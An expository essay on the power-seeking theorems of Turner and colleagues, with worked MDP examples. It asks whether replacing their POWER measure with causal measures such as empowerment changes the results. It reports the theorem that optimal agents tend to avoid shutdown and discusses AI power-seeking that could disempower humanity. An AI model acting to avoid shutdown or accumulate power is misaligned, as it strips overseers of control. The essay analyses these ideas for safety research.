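# Power-seeking theorems under causal definitions of power

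## What the original power-seeking theorems prove

Power-seeking theorems show that in certain environments, for most of the goals an agent might have, the best course of action keeps many options open. AI safety researchers developed them to give a rigorous basis to an older, informal claim called the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*: some things, such as staying in existence, raise the chance of reaching almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents with very different goals will probably pursue them.

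The best-known theorems come from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. Most later theorems build on its model, as Thorstad (2026) notes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critical review of the arguments for the thesis.

### The model and a small example

A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent receives that number at every step it spends there. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by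 γ^t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight.

Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and vary the reward function. Their running example has eight states. From Start the agent can do three things:

- shut down, which leads to a state Off that it can never leave;
- go left, through an entrance, into a room with two states, A and B;
- go right, through another entrance, into a room with two states, C and D.

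The agent cannot return to Start from either room. In the right-hand room, it can stay in C, stay in D, or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in A, but after one step in B it has to return to A. Every move in the example is certain to succeed, although the theorems also allow for chance.

Suppose that D has a reward of 1, every other state has a reward of 0, and γ = 1/2. The best policy is to go right, move to D and stay there. The rewards begin two steps after Start, so their discounted sum is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. This sum is the optimal value of Start for that reward function, which is the largest total discounted reward that any policy can collect from there. The usual notation is V*(s, γ), for a state s and a discount rate γ.

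### Option sets and POWER

Turner and colleagues describe each policy by the states it visits, which lets them compare states without choosing a reward function. A policy's visit distribution from a given starting state lists the discounted number of visits to every state. If an agent stays in A for ever, its discounted number of visits to A is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). If it starts in A and alternates between A and B, the discounted number of visits is 1/(1 − γ²) for A and γ/(1 − γ²) for B.

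A state's option set is the set of all visit distributions available from it. The option set of A contains the two patterns just given. Off has one option, since every policy does the same thing there. C has three: stay in C, alternate with D, or move to D at once and remain there. The definition covers only policies that always take the same action in the same state, so "wait in C for five steps, then move" does not count as an option. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of its visit count times the reward, and the optimal value is the largest such sum in the option set.

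Turner and colleagues start from what philosophers call the dispositional view of power, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value measures how well an agent can do by one goal, so they average it over a distribution of reward functions. After two corrections the result is the quantity that they call POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

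If each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the average optimal value at γ = 0.9 is 5 at Off and 6.5 at C. At γ = 0.99, these values rise to 50 and 66.5. They grow without limit as γ approaches 1, but only because a more patient agent adds up rewards over more steps. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ brings the total back to the scale of a single step. Subtracting R(s) removes the present state's reward, which is not part of the agent's control over the future because the agent is already in that state.

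After both corrections, Off has POWER 1/2 at every discount rate, because the agent receives the same reward forever and the mean of one uniform draw is 1/2. From C, the agent can settle in whichever of C and D has the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws falls below x with probability x², so its mean is 2/3, and C has POWER 2/3. State A falls between them, with POWER (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and approaches 7/12, about 0.58, as γ approaches 1. A has less POWER than C because an agent that prefers B can be there only every other step.

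POWER is at most the average of the highest reward in the environment, and a state attains this maximum if the agent can move from there to any state in one step and stay in whichever it chooses. With eight states whose rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the maximum is 8/9. If two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. A patient agent, with γ close to 1, therefore gains almost no POWER by moving within a reversible region, and large differences in POWER come from choices it cannot undo.

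### What "most reward functions" means

The figures of 1/2 and 2/3 depend on the uniform distribution. If the only possible reward function gives 1 to Off and 0 to everything else, Off has POWER 1 and C has POWER 0. A general theorem therefore needs a definition of "most" that does not depend on one distribution. Turner and colleagues define it by counting rearrangements.

The orbit of a reward function is the set of reward functions that result from reassigning its rewards among the states. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) lists a complete orbit for a simplified Pac-Man, in which the player either dies to a nearby ghost at once or survives to reach a cherry or an apple. Each function in the orbit assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in a different order.

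| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is best in four of the six cases because it leads to two outcomes, while death leads to one. This majority does not depend on anything specific to fruit or ghosts.

A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which contains every distribution that results from relabelling the states. Turner and colleagues say that one quantity is at least as large as another "for most" distributions if every orbit has at least as many members for which the first quantity is strictly larger as members for which it is strictly smaller. A single known reward function is a special case of a distribution, so the results do not require uncertainty about the agent's goal.

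The condition on the environment also involves relabelling. One option set contains a copy of another if swapping certain pairs of states turns every pattern in the smaller set into a pattern in the larger one. Swapping A with C and B with D turns "stay in A" into "stay in C", and "alternate between A and B" into "alternate between C and D". Both results belong to C's option set, so it contains a copy of A's. C's option set also includes moving to D and staying there. A's option set does not contain a copy of C's, because the agent cannot stay in B.

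Alternating between C and D is never better than staying in whichever gives more reward, so no reward function makes alternating the only best choice. The theorem about POWER therefore requires a copy of only those options in the smaller set that are uniquely best for some reward function at some discount rate.

### Two separate conclusions

The first conclusion is that if one state's option set contains a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions with bounded rewards, at every discount rate. C therefore tends to have more POWER than A, and A more than Off.

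The second compares actions by their optimality probability, which is the probability that an action is optimal when the reward function is drawn from a given distribution. Suppose the patterns available after one action contain a copy of those available after another, and the agent can reach the states in question only through those two actions. Then the first action's optimality probability is at least as high as the second's for most distributions, again at every discount rate. Going right and going left from Start meet these requirements.

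In the theorem, "most" can include an even split. For example, eight reward functions each give 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest, with γ strictly between 0 and 1. Going right is better for three of them, which place the reward in the right-hand entrance, in C or in D. Going left is better for another three, which place it in the left-hand entrance, in A or in B. The two actions tie when the reward is in Start or Off. The split is even although the right-hand room offers strictly more options. When the larger set has a useful option left over, the theorem adds only that the opposite tendency does not hold, which still allows an even split within a group of reward functions like this one. Turner and Tadepalli later proved a stronger result for cases where several distinct relabellings each turn a preference for the smaller set into one for the larger. With n suitable relabellings, the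 reward functions that favour the larger set outnumber those that favour the smaller by at least n to 1. In the Pac-Man orbit, n is 2.

Independent uniform rewards do give a strict ranking in the eight-state example. For an agent that cares almost entirely about the long run, direct calculation gives these figures:

| Action at Start | POWER of the state it leads to | Probability that it is optimal |
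|---|---|---|
| Go right | 0.67 | 47% |
| Go left | 0.58 | 29% |
| Shut down | 0.50 | 24% |

The two columns give the same order, but higher POWER does not in general imply a higher probability of being optimal. Turner and colleagues show this in an appendix with a counterexample. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. Thorstad's restatement of the result relies on the faulty inference, since it holds that states with more options have more power and tend to be optimal because of this.

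In one layout with these numbers, the agent can first step to X or Y. From X it can stay or move to Y, and from Y it can stay or move to Z, where it must remain. A patient agent in X can still settle in any of the three states, while one in Y can settle in only two, so X has more POWER. But X is the right first step only if X itself has the highest reward. If Y or Z has it, going through X only delays the agent. POWER averages how good the best plan is from a state, whereas optimality probability measures how often an action belongs to the best plan, so the two can rank options differently. The conclusions about POWER and optimality probability both follow from the copy condition, through a proof that pairs each case in favour of the smaller set with one in favour of the larger, but neither conclusion supports the other.

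### Average reward and shutdown

Thorstad also claims that in the eight-state environment, going left tends to be optimal over shutting down at every discount rate, just as going right does over going left. The copy condition does not establish the claim about shutdown. An agent that shuts down is in Off one step after Start and stays there, whereas an agent that enters a room must first spend a step in an entrance where it cannot remain, so no relabelling turns one pattern into the other.

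Suppose the eight rewards are losses of 1, 10, 100 and so on up to 10 million, in any arrangement, with γ = 1/2. Going right leads to more POWER than shutting down in two-thirds of the arrangements, but shutting down is more often the best action. Of every 60 arrangements, shutting down is best in 29, going right in 19 and going left in 12. This is because the step in the entrance adds another chance of a huge loss, and an impatient agent gives that step considerable weight.

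The published result about shutdown avoids this difficulty because it concerns agents that maximise average reward per step over an unlimited future. Passing through an entrance does not change that average, which depends only on the long-run pattern the agent ends up in. In the example, six patterns are available from Start: Off for ever, A for ever, half the time in each of A and B, C for ever, D for ever, and half the time in each of C and D. Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and neither shares states with the remaining patterns that matter, then an optimal pattern lies in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller, again for most distributions.

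A corollary applies to any state in which the agent can remain for ever. If at least one other such state is available, agents that maximise average reward tend to end up in some other long-run pattern instead of the given state. If at least two others are available, the opposite tendency does not hold. The eight reward functions that reward a single state illustrate this. Off is the only best destination under one of them, which places the reward in Off. Some other destination is strictly better than Off under the four that place it in A, B, C or D. Under the remaining three, the reward lies in Start or an entrance, and all destinations tie with an average of zero.

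By itself, the corollary describes only where agents settle, and an agent can pass through a state without settling there. A robot that tends not to idle forever at one spot can still cross that spot. Shutdown differs if designers represent it as a state with no exit, because an agent whose best destination lies elsewhere then has to avoid it altogether. Turner and colleagues therefore interpret the result as meaning that, for most reward functions, optimal agents avoid being switched off. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses this argument against the suggestion that people could simply turn off a misbehaving system.

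The reading is sound for the model, given that representation of shutdown, but it does not extend to everything in the 2021 paper. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they write that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They also leave open how the result about average reward carries over to optimal actions at discount rates just below 1.

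### Three assumptions and a definition

The route from these theorems to claims about real agents depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

In these theorems, "most" means a majority counted with equal weight for every reward function in an orbit. Designers do not choose reward functions by shuffling numbers among states, though, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members of an orbit are likelier than others to occur in practice. Tarsney (2025) objects in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that theorems of this family also assume a fairly specific kind of goal, in which the agent maximises, or has been trained to maximise, a discounted sum of separate rewards.

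The theorems require the environment to have certain symmetries. Turner and colleagues describe the condition for the results that hold at every discount rate as hard to satisfy, and one extra step in a doorway was enough to break it for shutdown. The condition for average reward is easier to meet in the regular environments common in reinforcement learning, but irregular randomness can break it too. The proofs also assume finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe.

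The theorems describe agents that follow an optimal policy for their reward function, but trained systems in complicated environments rarely do.

Besides these assumptions, the theorems rely on a particular definition of power. An agent in Off can't change anything, because the next state is Off whatever it does. Its POWER is still 1/2, because POWER measures how well things go by the agent's goals when it acts as well as it can, and things go moderately well on average even for an agent with no influence. If power is defined causally, as the difference an agent's actions make to what happens, then an agent in Off should have zero power. What happens to the theorems if a measure of causal influence replaces POWER?

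## Choosing a causal definition of power

The odd score for an agent stuck in Off is one reason to redefine power. Another is that if power means the ability to achieve one's goals, power may be useful by definition. We would then learn very little from a theorem showing that power is useful to agents with many different goals.

### Is power useful by definition?

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* raises this objection while using decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis. Suppose power is the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up. An ability that requires no sacrifice is never a drawback, and an ability to pursue one's ends helps in pursuing them, so more power is always worth having. Gallow replies that free birthday candles are worth having in the same sense, but this gives us no reason to expect a superintelligent machine to collect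 them. The definition also makes power relative to the agent's ends. An observer who doesn't know what an agent wants can't tell what power would look like for it, and has no reason to think that more power for the agent means less for people.

POWER avoids part of this objection because an observer can compute it without knowing the agent's reward function. Gallow places Turner and colleagues in a different group, with writers who define power as having more options. The objection to that group is nearly the opposite, that power might not be useful, because more options take longer to think through and having more options than others can cause resentment. Turner and colleagues' model leaves out the time spent deliberating, and other people matter in it only if the environment's rules include them.

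The charge of triviality is still partly right. The claim that an agent with a randomly drawn goal can expect to do well from a high-POWER state is close to a restatement of the definition of POWER. The claim that optimal agents tend to go to such states is not trivial in this way, because it can fail, as Turner and colleagues' own counterexample shows. Gallow similarly distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help with most projects, but few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes time and will probably fail.

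Tarsney replies to Gallow using definitions of power that don't refer to an agent's goals. In a finite decision tree, a lottery is a probability distribution over the final outcomes. On the simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney then considers agents with random goals, whose utilities come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, allows every pattern of utilities and gives total indifference a probability of zero. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Tarsney calls this strict convergence, whereas weak convergence requires only that the agent be at least as likely to choose it. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1.

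Tarsney concedes that the proofs are elementary but maintains that the results are still interesting. For one thing, they show that agents may give something up to gain power. Suppose one position offers only an equal chance of three outcomes, while another also lets the agent shift up to ten percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0 expects 0.5 from the first position and 0.6 from the second. To reach the second, it would accept a risk of almost one in six of getting the worst outcome instead.

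The results also cover several of the goals that Bostrom thought were convergent. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could have produced roughly the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. Free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because the agent can ignore it. The results do not cover the ordinary case in which each choice opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney accepts that one real option will rarely, if ever, keep open every possibility that another does.

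The reply works against Gallow's charge because its definition of power doesn't include utilities, so the connection between power and choice needs a proof. It also helps that, as Tarsney notes, Gallow's target was power relative to an agent's particular ends. A causal measure also leaves out utilities, and it assigns a number to the difference an agent's choices can make, with zero where they make none. The claim that agents with most goals seek power could then turn out to be false. A causal measure is arguably also closer to the worry about losing control of AI, since people have reason to care how much a system can change the world even if the changes do the system little good.

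### Ability and causation

Philosophers and political scientists have used both ideas. Hobbes described power as a person's present means to obtain some future apparent good. Abizadeh (2023), in *The Grammar of Social Power*, treats this as a source of the tradition that sees power as a relation between an agent and outcomes. The rival tradition sees power as a relation between people, in which one has power over another. Braham (2008), in *Social Power and Social Causation*, describes a long line of writers who see close similarities between power and causation, and for whom having the power to do something means being able to cause it. The line includes Herbert Simon, Robert Dahl and Jack Nagel, who wrote *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975). It also starts with Hobbes, which suggests how much the two ideas overlap, since people who can get what they want usually do so by causing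 it.

Causing an outcome and having power over it are not the same in some unusual cases. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, counts Nagel among those who think that power implies causation, and argues that causing an outcome is neither sufficient nor necessary for having exercised power over it. In one example, a man takes out his wallet to give alms, and a thief sees it and robs him. The man helped to cause the robbery but exercised no power. In another, a mafia godfather's henchmen guess his wishes and carry them out before he speaks. He has great power, although he has done nothing. Abizadeh concludes that the core of power is the capacity to obtain what one might want, so a powerful agent's outcomes must be ones the agent would welcome.

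Abizadeh grants that before the robbery in the wallet case, the man had the power to bring one about, and that an undercover police officer could use the same power on purpose. The case therefore counts against causal definitions that measure power by the effects an agent has actually had, but not against those that measure the effects an agent could have. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) finds the same division in the wider debate. Some theorists define power by its exercise, while others, including Peter Morriss and Steven Lukes in his later work, define it as a potential that an agent may never use. A definition can be causal and still concern potential. According to *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, for example, agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs.

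### Whose choices, which variable, compared with what

A claim that an agent has causal power is incomplete unless it specifies whose choices count as the cause, what variable they influence, and what alternative to compare the result with.

The godfather shows why the first of these matters. He has no influence over his henchmen's deeds if the cause is what he does, because he does nothing, but he has a lot if the cause is what he wishes, because they would have acted differently had he wished for something else. This ambiguity does not arise in a Markov decision process. An agent's reward function can affect the next state only through the actions it leads the agent to choose, so it is natural to treat the actions as the cause. These actions need not be the AI system's, however. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures the power of the people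 around a system, so that the system can try to preserve it.

The choice of variable can completely change how much power an agent is said to have. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced the empowerment measure in their 2005 paper *Empowerment*, give the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the reader's sense of their own moving hands counts too. They also imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the effect, they influence the neuron but nothing in their own experience. Klyubin and colleagues measure influence on the agent's own sensors. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent observes the state directly, so influence on its sensors is influence on the state.

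In Brian Barry's account, as *power and luck* (2012) describes it, whether people get what they want depends partly on what would have happened without their intervention. Barry calls the probability of getting what one wants without trying "luck", and the increase in that probability from trying "decisiveness". An actor has more power the more opposition it can overcome, so a powerful actor remains decisive even when other people's preferences are unfavourable.

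Something like Barry's distinction explains the POWER of an agent in Off. Under uniform rewards, any behaviour that ignores the rewards earns 1/2 per step on average, so Off's POWER of 1/2 is all luck. C's POWER of 2/3 consists of the 1/2 that the agent would have got anyway and the 1/6 it gains by choosing between C and D. Subtracting 1/2 would give Off a score of zero, which seems right, but the remainder would still be an average of rewards and would change if the rewards were distributed differently.

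### Setting an action instead of observing it

An agent's actions can be correlated with what happens next without influencing it. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) describes an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be in either room and turning never takes it out of the room. Someone who sees only the turns can then infer which room the agent is in now and which it will be in next. In the units explained below, each turn carries one bit of information about the next room. But the turn has no effect on which room that is. The two are correlated because the agent stays in the same room, and that room determines the turn.

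An intervention separates the two by setting the action directly, cutting it off from its usual causes, and leaving the rest of the system alone. If an experimenter makes the agent turn left in both rooms, it stays where it was each time, so it has no influence on which room it is in.

Klyubin and colleagues built this idea into the theory of empowerment. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they disregard the agent's actual behaviour, which they compare to removing its controller and studying the empty body. Instead, a random source independent of the rest of the system selects the actions. Any trace of that randomness in later sensor readings must have come through the actions, so it is evidence that the actions influenced the readings and were not merely correlated with them.

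In a Markov decision process, the rule for moving between states covers every action, even those the agent would never choose, so it already contains the information an experimenter would need. Because the current state includes everything relevant, no hidden factor can affect both the action and what follows. A causal measure can therefore use the same environment as Turner and colleagues' theorems.

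### Empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general-purpose objective for an organism or robot with no specific task. They noticed that a bacterium with plenty of sugar, a chimpanzee with high social rank and a person with money can all do more. They also drew on the board game Othello, where players discovered the value of mobility, the number of moves available in a position. But counting actions is a poor measure in general, because several actions can lead to the same result and a single action can lead to different results at different times. Information theory, which Claude Shannon developed to analyse communication, deals with both problems.

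The method treats the agent as someone sending a message to its own future. The action is the signal, the later state is what arrives, and the environment is the channel between them. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, which is the largest amount of information that the action can convey. For a state s, an action A and the next state S′, the definition is:

Empowerment(s) = the maximum, over all action probabilities p(a), of I(A; S′ | s)

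I(A; S′ | s) = Σ p(a) p(s′ | s, a) log₂ [p(s′ | s, a) / p(s′ | s)]

The sum covers every combination of action and next state. The fraction compares the probability of a next state after a particular action with its average probability across all actions, weighted by p(a). If the action makes no difference, the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is zero. The quantity I is called mutual information and is measured in bits because the logarithm is base 2.

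Mutual information alone is symmetric because the action carries as much information about the outcome as the outcome does about the action. Klyubin and colleagues therefore call it acausal. Channel capacity has a direction because maximizing over p(a) assumes that the agent completely controls its action, as if it had "free will".

When every action has a certain result, the calculation is short. The probability p(s′ | s, a) is 1 for the outcome that an action produces, so each term depends only on how often the agent produces that outcome. With two outcomes produced equally often, each has an average probability of 1/2, and log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) is 1 bit. A lopsided mix conveys less. If the agent produces one outcome 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, the information falls to 0.47 bits, so the even mix gives the maximum. In general, k certain and distinct outcomes give log₂ k bits.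 Three states from Turner and colleagues' example illustrate the first three values, looking one step ahead:

| State | Possible next states | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| C | C, D | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Start | Off, left entrance, right entrance | log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits |

An agent in Off now has no power, as a causal definition requires. Adding buttons that all did the same thing would not change its score.

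Unreliable actions lower an agent's empowerment. Suppose an agent has two actions, each of which produces its intended outcome 90 per cent of the time and the other outcome 10 per cent. Both outcomes are still possible, but empowerment is 0.53 bits, down from 1 bit when the actions are fully reliable. If each action produced the two outcomes with equal probability, empowerment would be zero, however varied the agent's future might be. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes empowerment as a combination of variety and controllability, so an agent needs both several possible outcomes and a reliable way of choosing among them.

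The definition also extends to n-step empowerment, where A is a sequence of n actions and the outcome is the state after the last one. Whoever applies the measure chooses the horizon n, and options beyond it do not count. A longer horizon may add little empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues note that in a uniform grid where every move succeeds, empowerment grows only with the logarithm of n, unless the agent comes within reach of something new, such as an object it can move.

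Later researchers have used empowerment as an objective for artificial agents, in line with the title of a companion paper by the same three researchers, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. The 2008 paper applied it to a cart with a pole hinged on top, a standard exercise where the usual goal is to keep the pole upright. *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment* (Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya, 2019) cites work showing that agents seeking high empowerment can balance such a pole without being rewarded for it. It also reports that combining empowerment with ordinary rewards improved the early performance of simulated robots. These agents seek empowerment because their designers made it part of the objective. The power-seeking theorems concern agents with other objectives, so the experiments are not evidence that those agents would seek empowerment.

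### Other candidates and the overlap with option sets

Empowerment is one of several causal definitions. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between actions and later states under the policy an agent actually follows, and it cannot exceed the agent's empowerment. Exercised influence is how much an agent's actual behaviour changes the outcome from a stated default. A control incentive is an optimal agent's incentive to influence a variable because that influence affects its utility. Power over other agents is the ability to change what they do or can do. In Dahl's version, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B "would not otherwise do".

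Empowerment, like POWER, is a measure of an option set. It depends only on the outcome distributions that the agent can cause by its choice of action. Two actions with identical effects count as one, and an action whose effects are a random mixture of the others' adds nothing. Turner and colleagues' option sets contain discounted visits to states over the whole future, while empowerment uses the probabilities of states at a chosen time. POWER averages the value of the best option over reward functions, whereas empowerment measures how clearly the options differ from one another and does not use rewards.

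Heitzig and Potham object to this last feature, arguing that empowerment has no clear interpretation as a capability to attain goals. Their alternative adds up how well a person could attain each of many possible goals and takes the logarithm of the total. The two measures agree in simple cases. If a person can attain any one of k goals with certainty, both equal log₂ k bits. For the two unreliable actions described earlier, if the goals are the two individual outcomes and delay does not matter, the simplest form of their measure gives log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits, while empowerment gives 0.53. Heitzig and Potham prove that under these conditions, and for a fully rational person, their measure is at least as high as empowerment. Like empowerment, it is zero when an outcome is inevitable, so a measure can refer to goals without rewarding luck the way POWER does.

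Exercised influence differs from all of these because it depends on what the agent does. Suppose two agents start in C, and one stays while the other moves to D. In C, both have a POWER of 2/3 under uniform rewards and 1 bit of empowerment. If the default is to stay in C, the first agent has no exercised influence and the second has some, even though they had the same options.

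## Which steps of the proof depend on the definition of power

The published version of the paper proves its conclusion about behaviour without using POWER, so replacing POWER with another measure does not affect that proof. The first draft, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019), described the chance that an action is optimal as roughly proportional to the power it gives the agent. If the claims about behaviour relied on a link of that kind, replacing POWER would put them in doubt.

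### Why POWER does not predict choices

The draft divided a state's POWER among the agent's options. An option contributes only under the reward functions that make it best, so its contribution is the probability that it is best multiplied by its average payoff when it is. According to the draft's last theorem, if one set of options contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, the first set is at least K times as likely to include the best option. The factor of 2 allows for differences in payoff. When rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a lasting outcome's average payoff when it is best is between 1/2 and 1.

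Two AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, noticed a problem with how Turner had interpreted this theorem. Turner, who writes on LessWrong as TurnTrout, published a correction in December 2019, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019). It explains that nobody can calculate an option's contribution without already knowing how often the option is best. The theorem was therefore partly circular as a prediction of behaviour, although Turner knew of no error in the proof.

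Shah also suggested an example showing that the option with more power isn't always more likely to be the best one. A school-leaver can go to college, which leads to either of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third career or to college. Trade school gives more power because all three careers are possible from there. But if only the careers carry rewards and every way of rewarding them is equally likely, going straight to college is best two-thirds of the time.

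The two-thirds figure depends on the schools having no rewards of their own. Suppose instead that both schools and all three careers have independent rewards from the same continuous distribution. A very patient agent then goes straight to college only half the time. College offers the best of the three careers with probability 2/3. Even then, the agent goes to trade school first if a step there gives more reward than a step in that career. The best career gives more reward than trade school with probability 3/4, and 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2.

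The counterexample in the appendix of Turner and colleagues' paper does not need unrewarded states. In the layout described earlier, where X leads to Y and Y leads to Z, empowerment gives the same ranking as POWER. From X, the agent can choose among three states to be in two steps later, but from Y it can choose between only two.

| First step | POWER of a very patient agent | Empowerment, two steps ahead | Probability that the step is optimal |
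|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3/4 | log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits | 1/3 |
| Y | 2/3 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | 2/3 |

Empowerment therefore predicts the agent's choice no better than POWER does. With a one-step horizon, both states have an empowerment of 1 bit, because from each the agent can either stay or move on. Any measure that assigns X a higher value because of its extra destination will favour the step that fewer agents take.

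The mismatch also does not depend on uniform rewards. X has at least as much POWER as Y for most bounded reward distributions, and the probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 hold whenever the three states' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Turner's 2022 thesis repeats the example under the heading "Seeking power can be a detour".

The mismatch does depend on discounting. An agent that maximises average reward loses nothing by passing through X, so X is an optimal first step for every reward function, while Y is optimal for only two-thirds of them. At a discount rate just below 1, the detour slightly reduces the agent's return, which is enough to lower the share of reward functions for which X is optimal from 1 to 1/3.

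### Pairing the reward functions

The published proof of the conclusion about behaviour relies on symmetry in the environment. Suppose an agent chooses between two doorways. The left one leads to a single lasting outcome, L, and the right one leads to a choice between two, R1 and R2. The agent spends one step in a doorway and cannot stay there. Swapping the two doorways, and L with R1, turns the only plan on the left into one of the plans on the right, so the right-hand options contain a copy of the left-hand one.

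We apply the same swap to a reward function that makes going left strictly better. At γ = 1/2, all the steps in a lasting outcome together count as much as the single step in the doorway. So each side's value, measured from its doorway, is the doorway's reward plus the reward of its best outcome.

| | Left doorway | L | Right doorway | R1 | R2 | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
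| Before the swap | 2 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| After the swap | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 11 |

The reversal would happen with any numbers that favour the left. After the swap, the agent can follow the copy of the left-hand plan on the right and earn what the original earned, 11, so going right is now worth at least 11. Going left is now worth 7, which is what the copy on the right earned before the swap. That plan was one of several on the right, so it cannot have earned more than the best of them, which earned 9. If R is the original reward function and R′ the swapped one, then:

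V_right(R′) ≥ V_left(R) > V_right(R) ≥ V_left(R′)

The middle inequality is the assumption that R favours the left. The outer two follow from the copy condition.

Every reward function that favours going left therefore has a partner that favours going right. The partner belongs to the same orbit, because it has the same rewards in different places. No two reward functions share a partner, since repeating the swap restores the original. So in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour going right as favour going left.

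The pairing guarantees only that going right is favoured at least as often as going left, but in the fork it is favoured twice as often. For a very patient agent the doorways hardly matter, and there are six ways to assign rewards of 9, 6 and 4 to the three outcomes. The two that put the 9 on L favour going left. Their partners, which put the 9 on R1, favour going right, and so do the two that put it on R2.

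If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, all six orderings are equally likely and ties have probability zero. Going right is then optimal with probability 2/3, whatever the distribution. A less patient agent gives more weight to the doorways, which are equally likely to favour either side. With uniform rewards, the probability that going right is optimal is about 62 per cent at γ = 1/2 and approaches 50 per cent as γ approaches zero.

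Turner and colleagues prove the general result by applying the same argument to distributions over reward functions. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, relabelling the states does not change the distribution, so the distribution's orbit has only one member. A claim about "most" of that orbit must therefore hold for the distribution itself.

The argument uses the agent's options, the value of each option and a count of reward functions. It does not use POWER, so redefining power cannot invalidate it. In the fork, a very patient agent with independent, identically distributed rewards will go right with probability 2/3 whether we measure power in average reward or in bits.

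Redefining power can still affect what we can conclude from this behaviour. The argument that Thorstad criticises concerns agents that aim to acquire power and disempower humanity in the process. A theorem about going right supports that argument only if there is also reason to think that going right brings power. Turner and colleagues give such a reason by also proving that the favoured action leads to at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. This result has its own proof, which could fail under a new definition.

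### Two conditions on where the agent can go

Proposition 6.9 in the published paper states both conclusions for actions. Besides the copy condition, each conclusion needs a condition on which states the agent can reach:

- For the conclusion about POWER, the agent must be unable to return to the state where it made the choice after taking the action with fewer options.
- For the conclusion about optimality, the agent must be able to reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of those actions, or an action with identical effects.

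The ban on returning ensures that the comparison includes everything the agent can do next. Policies in this model always take the same action in a given state, so an agent that goes left at Start would go left again whenever it came back. Without the ban, the POWER of the state on the left would also include plans that return to Start and then go right, which the comparison at Start leaves out. The proof needs no similar ban after the favoured action, because additional plans there can only strengthen the result.

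The condition on other routes matters because an optimal action has to beat every alternative. Suppose we add two shortcuts to the fork, one from Start straight to R1 and another from Start straight to R2. The right-hand options still contain a copy of the left-hand ones. Now give a reward of 1 to a single state and 0 to all the others, with γ strictly between 0 and 1:

| State with the reward | Best first action |
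|---|---|
| Left doorway | Go left |
| L | Go left |
| Right doorway | Go right |
| R1 | Take the shortcut to R1 |
| R2 | Take the shortcut to R2 |
| Start | All tie |

The shortcuts make going left optimal more often than going right, even though the right has more outcomes, because agents that want R1 or R2 no longer use the right-hand doorway to get there. The conclusion about behaviour therefore fails, but the conclusion about power still holds. With independent uniform rewards, the right-hand doorway has a POWER of 2/3 and a one-step empowerment of 1 bit, while the left-hand doorway has 1/2 and 0 bits.

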